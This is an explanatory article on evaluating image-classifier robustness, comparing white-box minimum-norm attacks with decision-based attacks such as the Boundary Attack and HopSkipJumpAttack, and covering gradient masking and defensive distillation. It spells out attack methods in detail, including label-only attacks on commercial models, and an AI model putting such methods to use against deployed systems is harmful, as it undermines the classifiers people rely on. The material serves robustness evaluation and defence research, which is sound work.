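# Decision-based and black-box attacks compared with white-box minimum-norm attacks in robustness evaluation

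## Minimum perturbations and why one attack is used to check another

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a class, such as "dog" or "7". An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier returns a different class. The difference between the changed input and the original is called the perturbation, and for neural networks it is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers commonly measure a classifier's robustness at a given input by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The larger this perturbation is, the more robust the classifier is at that input.

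For most neural networks, nobody can compute this smallest perturbation exactly, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model and recording the smallest successful perturbation they find. White-box attacks use the model's parameters, usually through gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. White-box attacks should therefore find perturbations at least as small, and they usually do. If a decision-based attack finds a smaller one, something has gone wrong with the white-box measurement, so it is worth running both.

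### Two optimisation problems and the curve that links them

Write x for the original image, y for its correct class and δ for the perturbation. The size of δ depends on the norm. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. A minimum-norm attack tries to solve this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖p, subject to: the label of x + δ differs from y, and x + δ is a valid image.

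(A valid image is one whose pixel values all stay in the permitted range, usually 0 to 1.) The solution is the minimum perturbation. Its size is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class switches. A fixed-budget attack starts instead from a limit ε chosen in advance:

maximise the loss at x + δ, subject to: ‖δ‖p ≤ ε, and x + δ is a valid image.

The loss here is a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct class. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, explain that the fixed-budget problem is easier because its constraints apply only to the perturbation δ, so the algorithm can shorten δ whenever a step makes it too long. The minimum-norm problem constrains the model's prediction, and a violation of that constraint can't be corrected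 so simply.

A curve of accuracy against perturbation size connects the two problems. Suppose a test set has four images. The model already misclassifies one, so its distance is 0, and the other three have distances of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε, so it is 75% at ε = 0, 50% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 1. If a better attack lowers the 0.9 distance to 0.3, accuracy at ε = 0.5 drops to 25%. If it lowers the 1.6 distance to 1.2 instead, accuracy at ε = 0.5 does not change, although the average distance falls. Two attacks can therefore find quite different distances and still give the same accuracy at a particular budget.

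A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve from one run, which is the main reason Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, prefer such attacks for evaluation. With a fixed-budget attack the curve takes more work. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran a binary search on ε for each image to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. The extra work pays off, because a single budget can give an accidental ranking. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models they compared moved by at least five places in an ℓ2 ranking when the budget changed. (CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.)

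### A classifier whose distance is known

For a linear classifier, the minimum perturbation has an exact formula. For example, a classifier with two input pixels, weights w = (3, 4) and b = −5 computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the sign of the score determines the class. This example ignores the limits on pixel values. At x = (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so a perturbation must lower the score by 5 to reach the boundary.

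In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest perturbation points in the direction opposite to the weight vector w. Its length is the score divided by the length of w, which is 5/√(9 + 16) = 1. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so both pixels can change by the same amount without increasing the norm. Each unit of change then lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, and the distance is 5/7. In the ℓ1 norm, the shortest perturbation changes only the pixel with the larger weight.

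| Norm | Distance | Minimum perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (0, −1.25) |
| ℓ2 | 5/5 = 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) |

Suppose an attack changes only the first pixel. It has to lower 3x₁ by 5, so it reaches the boundary after moving 5/3 ≈ 1.67. Any further step changes the class, so the adversarial example it produces is valid. But 5/3 overestimates the minimum ℓ2 distance by two thirds, and a researcher who had run only this attack would think the classifier more robust than it is.

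### How the white-box attacks search

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the linear formula repeatedly to neural networks. At each step, the algorithm replaces the classifier with the linear function that has the same score and gradient at the current point, then takes the exact minimum step for that function. It repeats this from each new point until the label changes, and finally lengthens the perturbation by 2% to carry the point over the boundary. With more than two classes, it computes the linearised distance to every other class at each step and moves towards the nearest one.

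A small example with a curved boundary shows how well this works and where it falls short. Let the score be x₁x₂ − 1 and start at (3, 1), where the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 3). The first step is −(2/10)·(1, 3) = (−0.2, −0.6), which leads to (2.8, 0.4) and a score of 0.12. The second step is tiny and lands almost exactly on the boundary. The total perturbation has ℓ2 length 0.674. The nearest boundary point is 0.662 away in a slightly different direction, because the boundary curves and the first step relied on a linear approximation at the starting point. The 2% error is harmless here, but the error may not be harmless on a network whose scores curve more sharply. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their method is greedy and is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

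The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, usually abbreviated C&W, turns the constraint on the label into a penalty. In its ℓ2 version it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ),

where g is a margin loss. In the form that seeks any wrong class, g is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, or zero once that difference is negative. The constant c sets the exchange rate between a small perturbation and a wrong label. On the linear example one can solve the problem by hand. With c = 0.2 the best compromise is δ = (−0.3, −0.4), which halves the score to 2.5 and leaves the label as it was. From c = 0.4 upwards the minimum lies on the boundary, at the correct answer (−0.6, −0.8). In a real network a large c causes trouble of its own, because the first gradient steps then chase the wrong label and ignore the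 length of δ. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, image by image. In their comparison of loss functions they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

The choice of loss affects how small a perturbation the attack finds. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses, and the worst gave perturbations about three times as large as the best. Cross-entropy, which most networks train with and earlier work had favoured, did badly. Its gradient was around 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and around 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight c large enough to move the search away from the original image was far too large near the adversarial example. The margin loss uses logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and these change at a much steadier rate. On a classifier for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes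 of photographs, the C&W attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) addresses the fixed-budget problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a version that starts at a random point within the ℓ∞ budget. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the budget, a projection brings it back to the nearest permitted point. On the linear example, each step lowers both pixels until they reach the limit, so the score ends at 5 − 7ε. The attack fails with a budget of 0.5, which leaves the score at 1.5, but succeeds with a budget of 0.8, which lowers it to −0.6. A binary search between these two budgets would recover the threshold of 5/7.

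Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find points with a much higher loss. They added that isolated points of this kind might exist, and that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case.

Later minimum-norm methods use steps that need little compute, like PGD's. DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), from Rony and colleagues, adjusts the direction and length of δ separately. Each iteration takes a gradient step to improve the direction, then rescales δ to a prescribed ℓ2 length. That length shrinks by 5% if the current image is adversarial and grows by 5% if it is not, so the search approaches the boundary from both sides without needing a constant c. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DDN came within 5% of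 C&W's average distance after 100 gradient computations, compared with about 54,000 for C&W. FMN (Fast Minimum-norm), from Pintor and colleagues, extends this approach to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. It first estimates the distance with the linear formula above, and it shortens δ only when δ exceeds the current limit, because constant rescaling interferes with the search in the sparse norms. By July 2026, the pool of minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled contained DDN and FMN but neither DeepFool nor C&W.

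These methods can give very different results on the same model. When Rony and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, its accuracy was 38.3% under DeepFool and 0.2% under C&W. On an MNIST model that Mądry's group had made robust by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated as the model learns), accuracy at a limit of 1.5 was 93.1% under DeepFool, 73.0% under C&W and 69.9% under DDN. Taking the smallest perturbation that any of the three found for each image lowered accuracy to 67.3%, so even DDN, the strongest of the three here, had missed closer adversarial examples on some images.

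### What the attacker can observe

Dong and colleagues sort attacks into four levels by the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. A score-based attacker runs the model on chosen inputs and sees the class probabilities. Each run is called a query. A decision-based attacker also sends queries but sees only the predicted class. A transfer-based attacker gets none of this feedback, so they train a substitute model on similar data, compute adversarial examples for it and try those on the target.

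In the linear example, an attacker with white-box access can read the gradient (3, 4) directly. An attacker who sees only scores needs extra queries to find it. A query at (2.1, 1) returns 5.3 instead of 5, which shows that the first weight is 3, and one more query reveals the second. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, one query per pixel value would mean more than 268,000 queries for a single gradient, so several score-based attacks estimate the gradient from random directions instead.

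If the attacker sees only labels, both of those queries return the same class as before, and the attacker learns almost nothing. Labels give information about direction only at the decision boundary. Decision-based attacks such as the Boundary Attack therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move along the boundary towards the original.

The result of a transfer-based attack depends on how similar the substitute model is to the target. In the linear example, the attacker might train a substitute with weights (4, 3) and move the input against those weights. Each unit of ℓ2 movement then lowers the target's score by 24/5 = 4.8, compared with 5 in the best direction, so the boundary is 1.04 away along this path. A substitute with weights (1, 0) would produce the same poor search along the first axis as before.

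### Why a weaker attacker can check a stronger one

An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of size d shows that the minimum perturbation is at most d, but not how much smaller it might be. Carlini and Wagner explain that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while proofs give a lower bound and are much harder to obtain. Scionis and colleagues write this upper bound for every attack in their pool. It holds for DeepFool, C&W, DDN and FMN, and for any attack that uses only labels, because the minimum perturbation depends on the model, the image and the norm, not on what the attacker can see.

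A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, because someone with the model's parameters can compute its scores and labels and can also train a substitute model. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best possible black-box attack. Let W be the distance found by a particular white-box attack, B the distance found by a black-box attack, and M the true minimum. Then M ≤ W and M ≤ B. If B < W, then M < W, so the white-box attack has not found the minimum for that image. If B ≥ W, the comparison does not show how close W is to M.

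The linear example illustrates this asymmetry. The search along the first axis gave 5/3, and a search along the second axis gives 5/4, which shows that the first estimate was too large. But 5/4 is also too large, since the ℓ2 distance is 1. If 5/4 had been the estimate and the search along the first axis had been the check, the check would have returned a larger number and would not have revealed that the estimate was 25% too high.

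A fair comparison also requires that both attacks use the same norm, images and permitted pixel range, and that the results include failures. Averaging only over successes makes an attack that succeeds only on easy images look better than it is. Rony and colleagues avoided this when computing medians by assigning each failed attack the distance to a uniform grey image. The black-box attack also needs enough queries, because if it stops early, it will return large perturbations for both fragile and robust models.

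If a black-box attack finds a smaller perturbation than a white-box attack did, the white-box search failed to find the minimum, but the comparison doesn't show why. Sometimes the cause is the software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close each came, over the whole accuracy curve, to the best result of all the attacks they had tested. On CIFAR-10, APGD, a version of PGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attributed such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

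A second gradient attack often takes less compute than a black-box one, and the disagreements between DeepFool, C&W and DDN show that it can catch many failures. But gradient attacks share assumptions, and Pintor and colleagues point out that most of them are small variations on a single technique and tend to fail together. If the gradient is uninformative, running five attacks that follow it may add little to running one. A decision-based attack can also fail, but for different reasons.

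### Gradient masking

The most studied reason that attacks fail together is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though small adversarial perturbations exist. Masking can arise by accident or by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's construction necessarily causes, and reports it in seven defences from a single conference.

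Saturation is the simplest cause of gradient masking. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. When one logit is far above the rest, its probability is practically 1 and hardly changes with the input. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, pushed networks into this state. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits at 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The probabilities of the wrong classes were then so close to zero that standard computer arithmetic rounded them to zero, which made the gradient zero too. Earlier attacks had succeeded only 0.5% of the time. Masking depends partly on where in the network an attack takes its gradient, however, and the C&W attack, which takes it from the logits before the softmax, succeeded on every image. The average MNIST perturbation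 against the easiest target class rose only from 1.36 on the ordinary network to 1.7 on the distilled one.

Non-differentiable steps, such as compressing the input with JPEG or reducing the number of possible pixel values, are another cause. Athalye and colleagues call the result shattered gradients. Suppose the linear classifier first rounds its inputs to whole numbers. Near (2, 1) the score is now constant at 5, so the gradient is zero and DeepFool, C&W and PGD have no direction to follow. But the point (1.49, 0.49) rounds to (1, 0), which scores −2. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.72 therefore changes the class, where the classifier without rounding needed a length of 1. Rounding has made the classifier less robust at this input while also preventing gradient-based attacks from working there. An attack that uses only labels and starts on the far side of the boundary still works.

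If a model adds noise or resizes the image at random before classifying it, the gradient changes from one evaluation to the next, and a step that helped on one draw may not help on another. An attacker can address this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Random answers disturb black-box attacks too. Dong and colleagues found randomised defences generally more resistant than others to query-based attacks, so black-box attacks are a somewhat less reliable check on these defences. Athalye and colleagues list one further problem, which is that gradients can vanish or explode when a defence runs the input through a network many times.

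*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) reports unintended gradient masking in MNIST classifiers trained with differential privacy, a method that clips the training updates and adds noise to them so that the model reveals little about individual training images. Earlier work had suggested that some settings also improved robustness. Under one strong privacy setting, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100% after about ten steps. The Boundary Attack changed the label within an ℓ2 distance of 1 on 98.3% of the images, against 19.1% for the same architecture with ordinary training. PGD ran in the ℓ∞ norm, so its success rate is not directly comparable with the Boundary Attack's. C&W, which did run in ℓ2, also found the private network less robust, reaching full success at a perturbation of 0.29 compared with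 1.20 for the ordinary network, so a second white-box attack would have been enough to expose the problem.

C&W alone would not have been enough on three other networks, which Boenisch and colleagues trained with settings chosen to provoke gradient masking. It needed perturbations of between 1.34 and 1.82 on these networks, more than on the ordinary network, which would suggest that the private networks were more robust. But the Boundary Attack succeeded within a distance of 1 on 81% to 95% of the images, compared with 19.1% on the ordinary network. Most of the private networks' gradients were exactly zero, and the rest were extremely large.

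A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is among the usual warning signs of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had begun to treat the absence of five such signs as evidence that gradients are not masked, and argued that these signs do not cover every existing case of masking.

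## The Boundary Attack on ordinary and distilled networks

Until late 2017, no decision-based attack was effective against networks that classify ordinary photographs. An attacker who saw only labels could search along a random direction until the label changed, but the perturbations were orders of magnitude larger than those of gradient-based attacks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack and compared it with three white-box attacks on the same networks. The paper also tested it on two networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that saturates the softmax and so leaves an attack without gradients. On the ordinary networks, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were nearly as small as the best white-box ones, and on one network they were slightly smaller. Finding them took more than a million queries per image on ResNet-50,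 a standard ImageNet network.

### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, usually far from the original, and moves towards the original, whereas DeepFool, C&W and PGD start at or near the original and move away from it. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong class counts, the algorithm creates the starting image by drawing every pixel value at random, and draws again if the model assigns the result to the original's class. In a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class, it starts from a real image of that class.

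Each round then has two moves:

1. The algorithm adds a small random perturbation to the current image and projects the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image. The new image is as far from the original as before, but in a slightly different direction.
2. If the model still misclassifies the image, the algorithm moves it a short way straight towards the original and queries the model again. If the label is still wrong, the new image replaces the current one.

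When a move brings back the correct label, the algorithm discards it and draws another random perturbation.

The linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 illustrates one round. The original is (2, 1), and the nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2), at a distance of 1. Suppose the walk has reached (0.3, 1), where the score is −0.1 and the distance is 1.7. A sideways move keeps the point at a distance of 1.7 from the original. If it goes up to (0.31, 1.17), the score is 0.60, so the label is correct again and the algorithm rejects the move. If it goes down to (0.31, 0.83), the score is −0.75, which leaves room to move closer to the original. Shortening the distance by 10%, to 1.53, gives a score of −0.18, so the label is still wrong and the algorithm keeps the new point. Over many rounds the point moves towards (1.4, 0.2), although the algorithm uses only the sign of the score.

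The attack depends on well-chosen sizes for its sideways and inward steps, and it adjusts both as it runs. Over a short enough distance the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all random sideways steps should stay on the wrong-class side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the algorithm shortens them. If the share is close to half or higher, it lengthens them. It adjusts the inward step in the same way, based on how often that step succeeds. In the standard implementation, both sizes start at 0.01 relative to the current distance and change by a factor of 1.5, according to *Decision-based attacks*, part of the documentation for Foolbox, a Python package by the same researchers.

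Inward steps must shrink as the walk approaches the minimum. In the linear example, a point in the best direction at a distance of 1.01 can move inwards by only 1%, and any sideways rotation of more than about 8 degrees takes it back into the correct class. The search has converged once the inward step is close to zero.

### Perturbation sizes on ordinary networks

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Brendel and colleagues used the network architectures from Carlini and Wagner's experiments and 1,000 random test images from each dataset. For ImageNet, they used 250 images and the pretrained networks VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. The three white-box baselines were DeepFool, C&W and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then looks for the shortest single step that changes the label. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) describes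 a version in which that step changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the ℓ∞ norm better than the ℓ2 norm used in this comparison.

The published score is the median over images of ‖δ‖²/N, where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm and N is the number of input values. Multiplying a score by N and taking the square root gives an ordinary ℓ2 norm, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. ResNet-50 takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so N is 150,528. The Boundary Attack's score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ then corresponds to a norm of about 0.12, and DeepFool's 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 0.11. The same conversion for all five networks gives these median perturbations:

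| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.74 | 0.277 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.133 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| C&W | 1.31 | 0.152 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.131 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The Boundary Attack did better than C&W on four of the five networks and better than DeepFool on two. Its median was never more than 28% above that of the best white-box attack. On CIFAR-10 it had the lowest median, though only 2% below DeepFool's. A white-box attack that found the smaller perturbation on every image could not have had the higher median, so DeepFool and C&W each missed a closer adversarial example that the Boundary Attack found on at least some CIFAR-10 images. The white-box searches were imperfect even though nobody had modified these networks to hide their gradients.

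Medians do not show how often each attack did best. Rauber and colleagues recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image. Scionis and colleagues still base their 2026 evaluation on this per-image minimum.

The C&W results are a weaker baseline than they look, because C&W is sensitive to its settings and Brendel and colleagues left them all at their defaults. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) found that a learning rate ten times too high or too low worsened C&W's results by almost 50%, and that larger errors made the attack useless. When they tried up to 96 combinations of settings, C&W reached a median of 0.14 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.18 at default settings in 2017. The two experiments used different samples of images, so tuning may not explain all of the improvement. But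 0.14 is close enough to the Boundary Attack's 0.12 that its 2017 lead over C&W on this network is weak evidence that it is the stronger attack.

Default settings do not fully explain the ranking, however. Carlini and Wagner had reported average perturbations on CIFAR-10 of 0.17 for their own attack and 0.85 for DeepFool. The 2017 experiment used the same architecture and gave a similar figure for C&W but only 0.133 for DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner had written their own version of DeepFool, while Brendel and colleagues used the one in Foolbox. Averages are also more sensitive than medians to a few difficult images. Whatever the cause, the reported strength of DeepFool, a white-box baseline, varied by much more than the gap between the Boundary Attack and its competitors.

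In targeted attacks, C&W had a smaller median perturbation than the Boundary Attack on all three networks that Brendel and colleagues tested. Converted to norms, the medians were 2.26 for the Boundary Attack and 1.94 for C&W on MNIST, 0.32 and 0.30 on CIFAR-10, and 1.22 and 0.93 on VGG-19. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack for a chosen target. For the untargeted figures in their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, they ran it against every wrong class and kept the result for the easiest one. They warn that a single untargeted run is faster but often less accurate. This may partly explain why C&W compared less well in the untargeted experiment.

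All of these perturbations are tiny. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's typical change per pixel value was 0.0003 of the full range, less than a tenth of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. An ordinary image file cannot store changes that small. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem, so they rounded their adversarial examples to whole levels, then repaired any that had stopped working by changing one pixel value at a time. The distances in the table therefore apply to continuous inputs, and an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files would need somewhat larger changes.

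### The cost in queries, and two different minima

Brendel and colleagues counted how many times each attack ran ResNet-50 and averaged the counts over 20 images. A forward pass computes the prediction and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 |
| C&W | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

The Boundary Attack needs so many passes because it chooses directions at random. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 0.26% of its length along any particular line, so almost all of a sideways step is wasted. DeepFool instead uses each gradient to find a useful direction.

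A million queries per image is a lot for a routine check. The attack ensembles that Scionis and colleagues evaluated in 2026 have budgets of 4,000 to 12,000 passes in total. Later decision-based attacks reduced the number of queries. For example, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates the gradient's direction from labels at the boundary. More recently, the evolutionary search in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Hoos and Münz, 2026) ran more than three times as fast on ImageNet as any other attack in the paper's comparison.

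The Boundary Attack also makes most of its visible progress early. In one targeted example, the walk started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would have seen only the cat, while the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian. An attacker who only wants an inconspicuous change could stop there, but a researcher measuring robustness has to continue because the distance to the cat photograph is still falling.

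To see how much the result depends on chance, Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image. The runs ended at two clearly different perturbations of similar size. This can happen when, for example, the correct class occupies a strip between two parallel lines. Suppose the original image lies at distance 1 from one line and 1.05 from the other. A walk that starts beyond the farther line will approach that line and stop at 1.05, because small sideways steps cannot carry it across the strip. Its perturbation is only 5% longer than the shortest one but points in the opposite direction. So two attacks, or two runs of the same attack, can find unrelated perturbations of nearly equal size.

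Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. A few perturbations were about as small per pixel as those on VGG-19, but most were roughly 100 to 300 times larger and sometimes left slightly visible noise. The models may have been more robust, or the attack's walk may have ended far from the minimum. The researchers could not run a white-box attack to help determine which, because they had no access to the models' parameters.

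### Why distillation stops gradients but not labels

Defensive distillation changes how a network is trained, through a number called the temperature, T. The softmax divides the logits z by T before turning them into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed first training a network at a high temperature, such as 100, which makes its probabilities more even. These probabilities then serve as labels for the training images, so a digit might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1". A second network of the same shape trains on these soft labels at the same temperature and finally runs at temperature 1. On one network, the success rate of the attack they used fell from 95% to below 0.5%. They attributed gains of this kind to a reduction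 in the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

The reduction comes from the change in temperature. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the second network learns logits about 100 times larger to make confident predictions. At temperature 1, the softmax no longer scales these logits down.

In the linear example, let the score be the difference between the logits of two classes. At (2, 1) the score is 5, and the softmax gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7%. Multiplying all the weights by 100, as distillation roughly does, raises the score to 500 and lowers that probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to this probability, so it becomes zero too.

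But the score changes sign at the same points as before, so the nearest boundary point is still 1 away and every input keeps its label. Given the same random numbers, the Boundary Attack would follow the same path to the same point. DeepFool's linear formula would also still give the correct distance if applied to the score, since 500/500 = 1.

Real distillation retrains the network, so its boundary can move. Brendel and colleagues trained distilled versions of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with Carlini and Wagner's code, and gave the Boundary Attack only the predicted class. FGSM failed on both distilled networks. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's score rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ on the ordinary network to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on the distilled one, an 8% increase in norm, from 1.68 to 1.81. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the norm from 0.13 to 0.20.

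Brendel and colleagues describe these sizes as fairly similar and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. That fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where the perturbation grew by about half. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack had also needed larger perturbations on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, where the average for the easiest target class rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Even so, a norm of 0.20 typically changes each pixel value by less than one brightness level, so distillation provides far less protection than a success rate below 0.5% had suggested.

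### The fault lay in the loss

The only white-box attack in the distillation experiment was FGSM, the weakest of the three baselines on ordinary networks. The experiment therefore shows that an attack using only predicted labels could expose the gradient masking, but it doesn't show that white-box access was insufficient. Carlini and Wagner had already broken the defence with gradients in 2016. Stronger evidence for decision-based attacks came in 2018, when they found smaller perturbations than several gradient attacks did on an adversarially trained MNIST model.

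According to Brendel and colleagues, gradient attacks regain a success rate of almost 100% on distilled networks when they use the logits instead of the probabilities. This is true of C&W, and Carlini and Wagner also made L-BFGS, the oldest optimisation-based attack, work again by computing its loss from the logits. But this change did not make every attack work.

The attack that Papernot and colleagues used to test distillation changes a few pixels at a time to fully on or fully off, picking pixels that raise the score of the target class and lower the scores of the others. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explain why this attack fails on distilled networks even when it uses the logits. It gives equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes that are far too unlikely to be predicted. Raising such a logit from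 −100 to −90 makes no practical difference to the prediction, yet it can cause the attack to reject a useful pixel. Distillation worsens this flaw by making all the logits larger.

To fix the attack, Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before applying the softmax and taking the gradient, and they used a simpler rule for choosing pixels. Against the distilled network, the modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded on only 86% of images and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

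Dividing the logits by T should restore the gradients for FGSM too, but distillation still stopped it, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by several of the inventors of distillation, reports that FGSM failed when run directly on distilled MNIST-type classifiers but succeeded when run on an undistilled substitute, which still had usable gradients, and transferred, at every temperature tested. A transfer-based attack using the crude FGSM method had therefore exposed the problem nearly two years before the Boundary Attack did.

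The inventors revised the defence in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), where they addressed the numerical instability and tested for masking by transferring attacks from a substitute model. White-box and black-box attacks had comparable success on the new version, which they took as a sign that masking was less likely. This is reasonable evidence, but not proof. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that attacks simpler and older than C&W can also get past the original defence, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, still treats distillation as insufficient on its own.

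White-box attacks can also follow the boundary, as the Boundary Attack does. The attack that Brendel and colleagues published in 2019 starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original image, but uses gradients to choose each step. At every point it approximates the boundary by a flat surface and finds the step of limited length along that surface that brings the image closest to the original. Gradients tend to be more reliable on the boundary than at the original image. On the boundary of a distilled network, for example, the two leading classes have equal logits, so neither probability is close to 1 and the softmax is not saturated between them.

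This attack usually came close to its final distance after 10 to 20 queries, while C&W often needed several hundred. On a distilled MNIST network, this attack's median perturbation was 1.07, the same as DDN's and slightly below the 1.09 of a tuned C&W. The Boundary Attack's 1.81 came from a separately trained distilled network, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, stopped well short of the minimum.

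## HopSkipJumpAttack and its successors: finding a direction from labels alone

The Boundary Attack discards every sideways step that brings back the correct label, even though that label shows which side of the boundary the step leads to. Chen and colleagues introduced HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) in 2019. It tests a batch of random directions at one boundary point and combines all the resulting labels, including the correct ones, to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A white-box attack can compute the same direction from a single gradient.

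### One iteration

HSJA starts from a misclassified image, as the Boundary Attack does. Let φ(z) be +1 if the model misclassifies the image z and −1 if it does not. (In a targeted attack, φ is +1 only for the target class.) Each iteration has three stages:

1. A binary search along the line between the current image and the original finds a point x just on the wrong-class side of the boundary.
2. The algorithm draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1, queries the model at x + δu for each of them, with a small δ, and computes (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u. This sum keeps the directions that lead to the wrong class and reverses those that lead back to the correct one, so the average points into the wrong-class region.
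3. The algorithm moves from x along this average. The first step it tries is the current distance to the original divided by √t, where t is the number of the iteration, and it halves the step until the model misclassifies the result. The next binary search then returns to the boundary.

A linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 shows how much one iteration can reduce the distance. Suppose the original is (2, 1) and the binary search has ended at (0.33, 1), at a distance of 1.67. The algorithm tests steps right, left, up and down. Right and up lead back to the correct class, so it reverses them. The average of the four directions, scaled to length 1, is then (−0.71, −0.71). The true normal is (−0.6, −0.8), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99. Stepping 1.67 in the estimated direction and returning to the boundary gives (0.93, 0.56), at a distance of 1.16. A second iteration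 reduces the distance to 1.07.

If HSJA used the same four test directions in every iteration, the distance would never fall below 1.01, which is the minimum distance, 1, divided by 0.99. Instead, it draws new random directions each time, so the error keeps changing.

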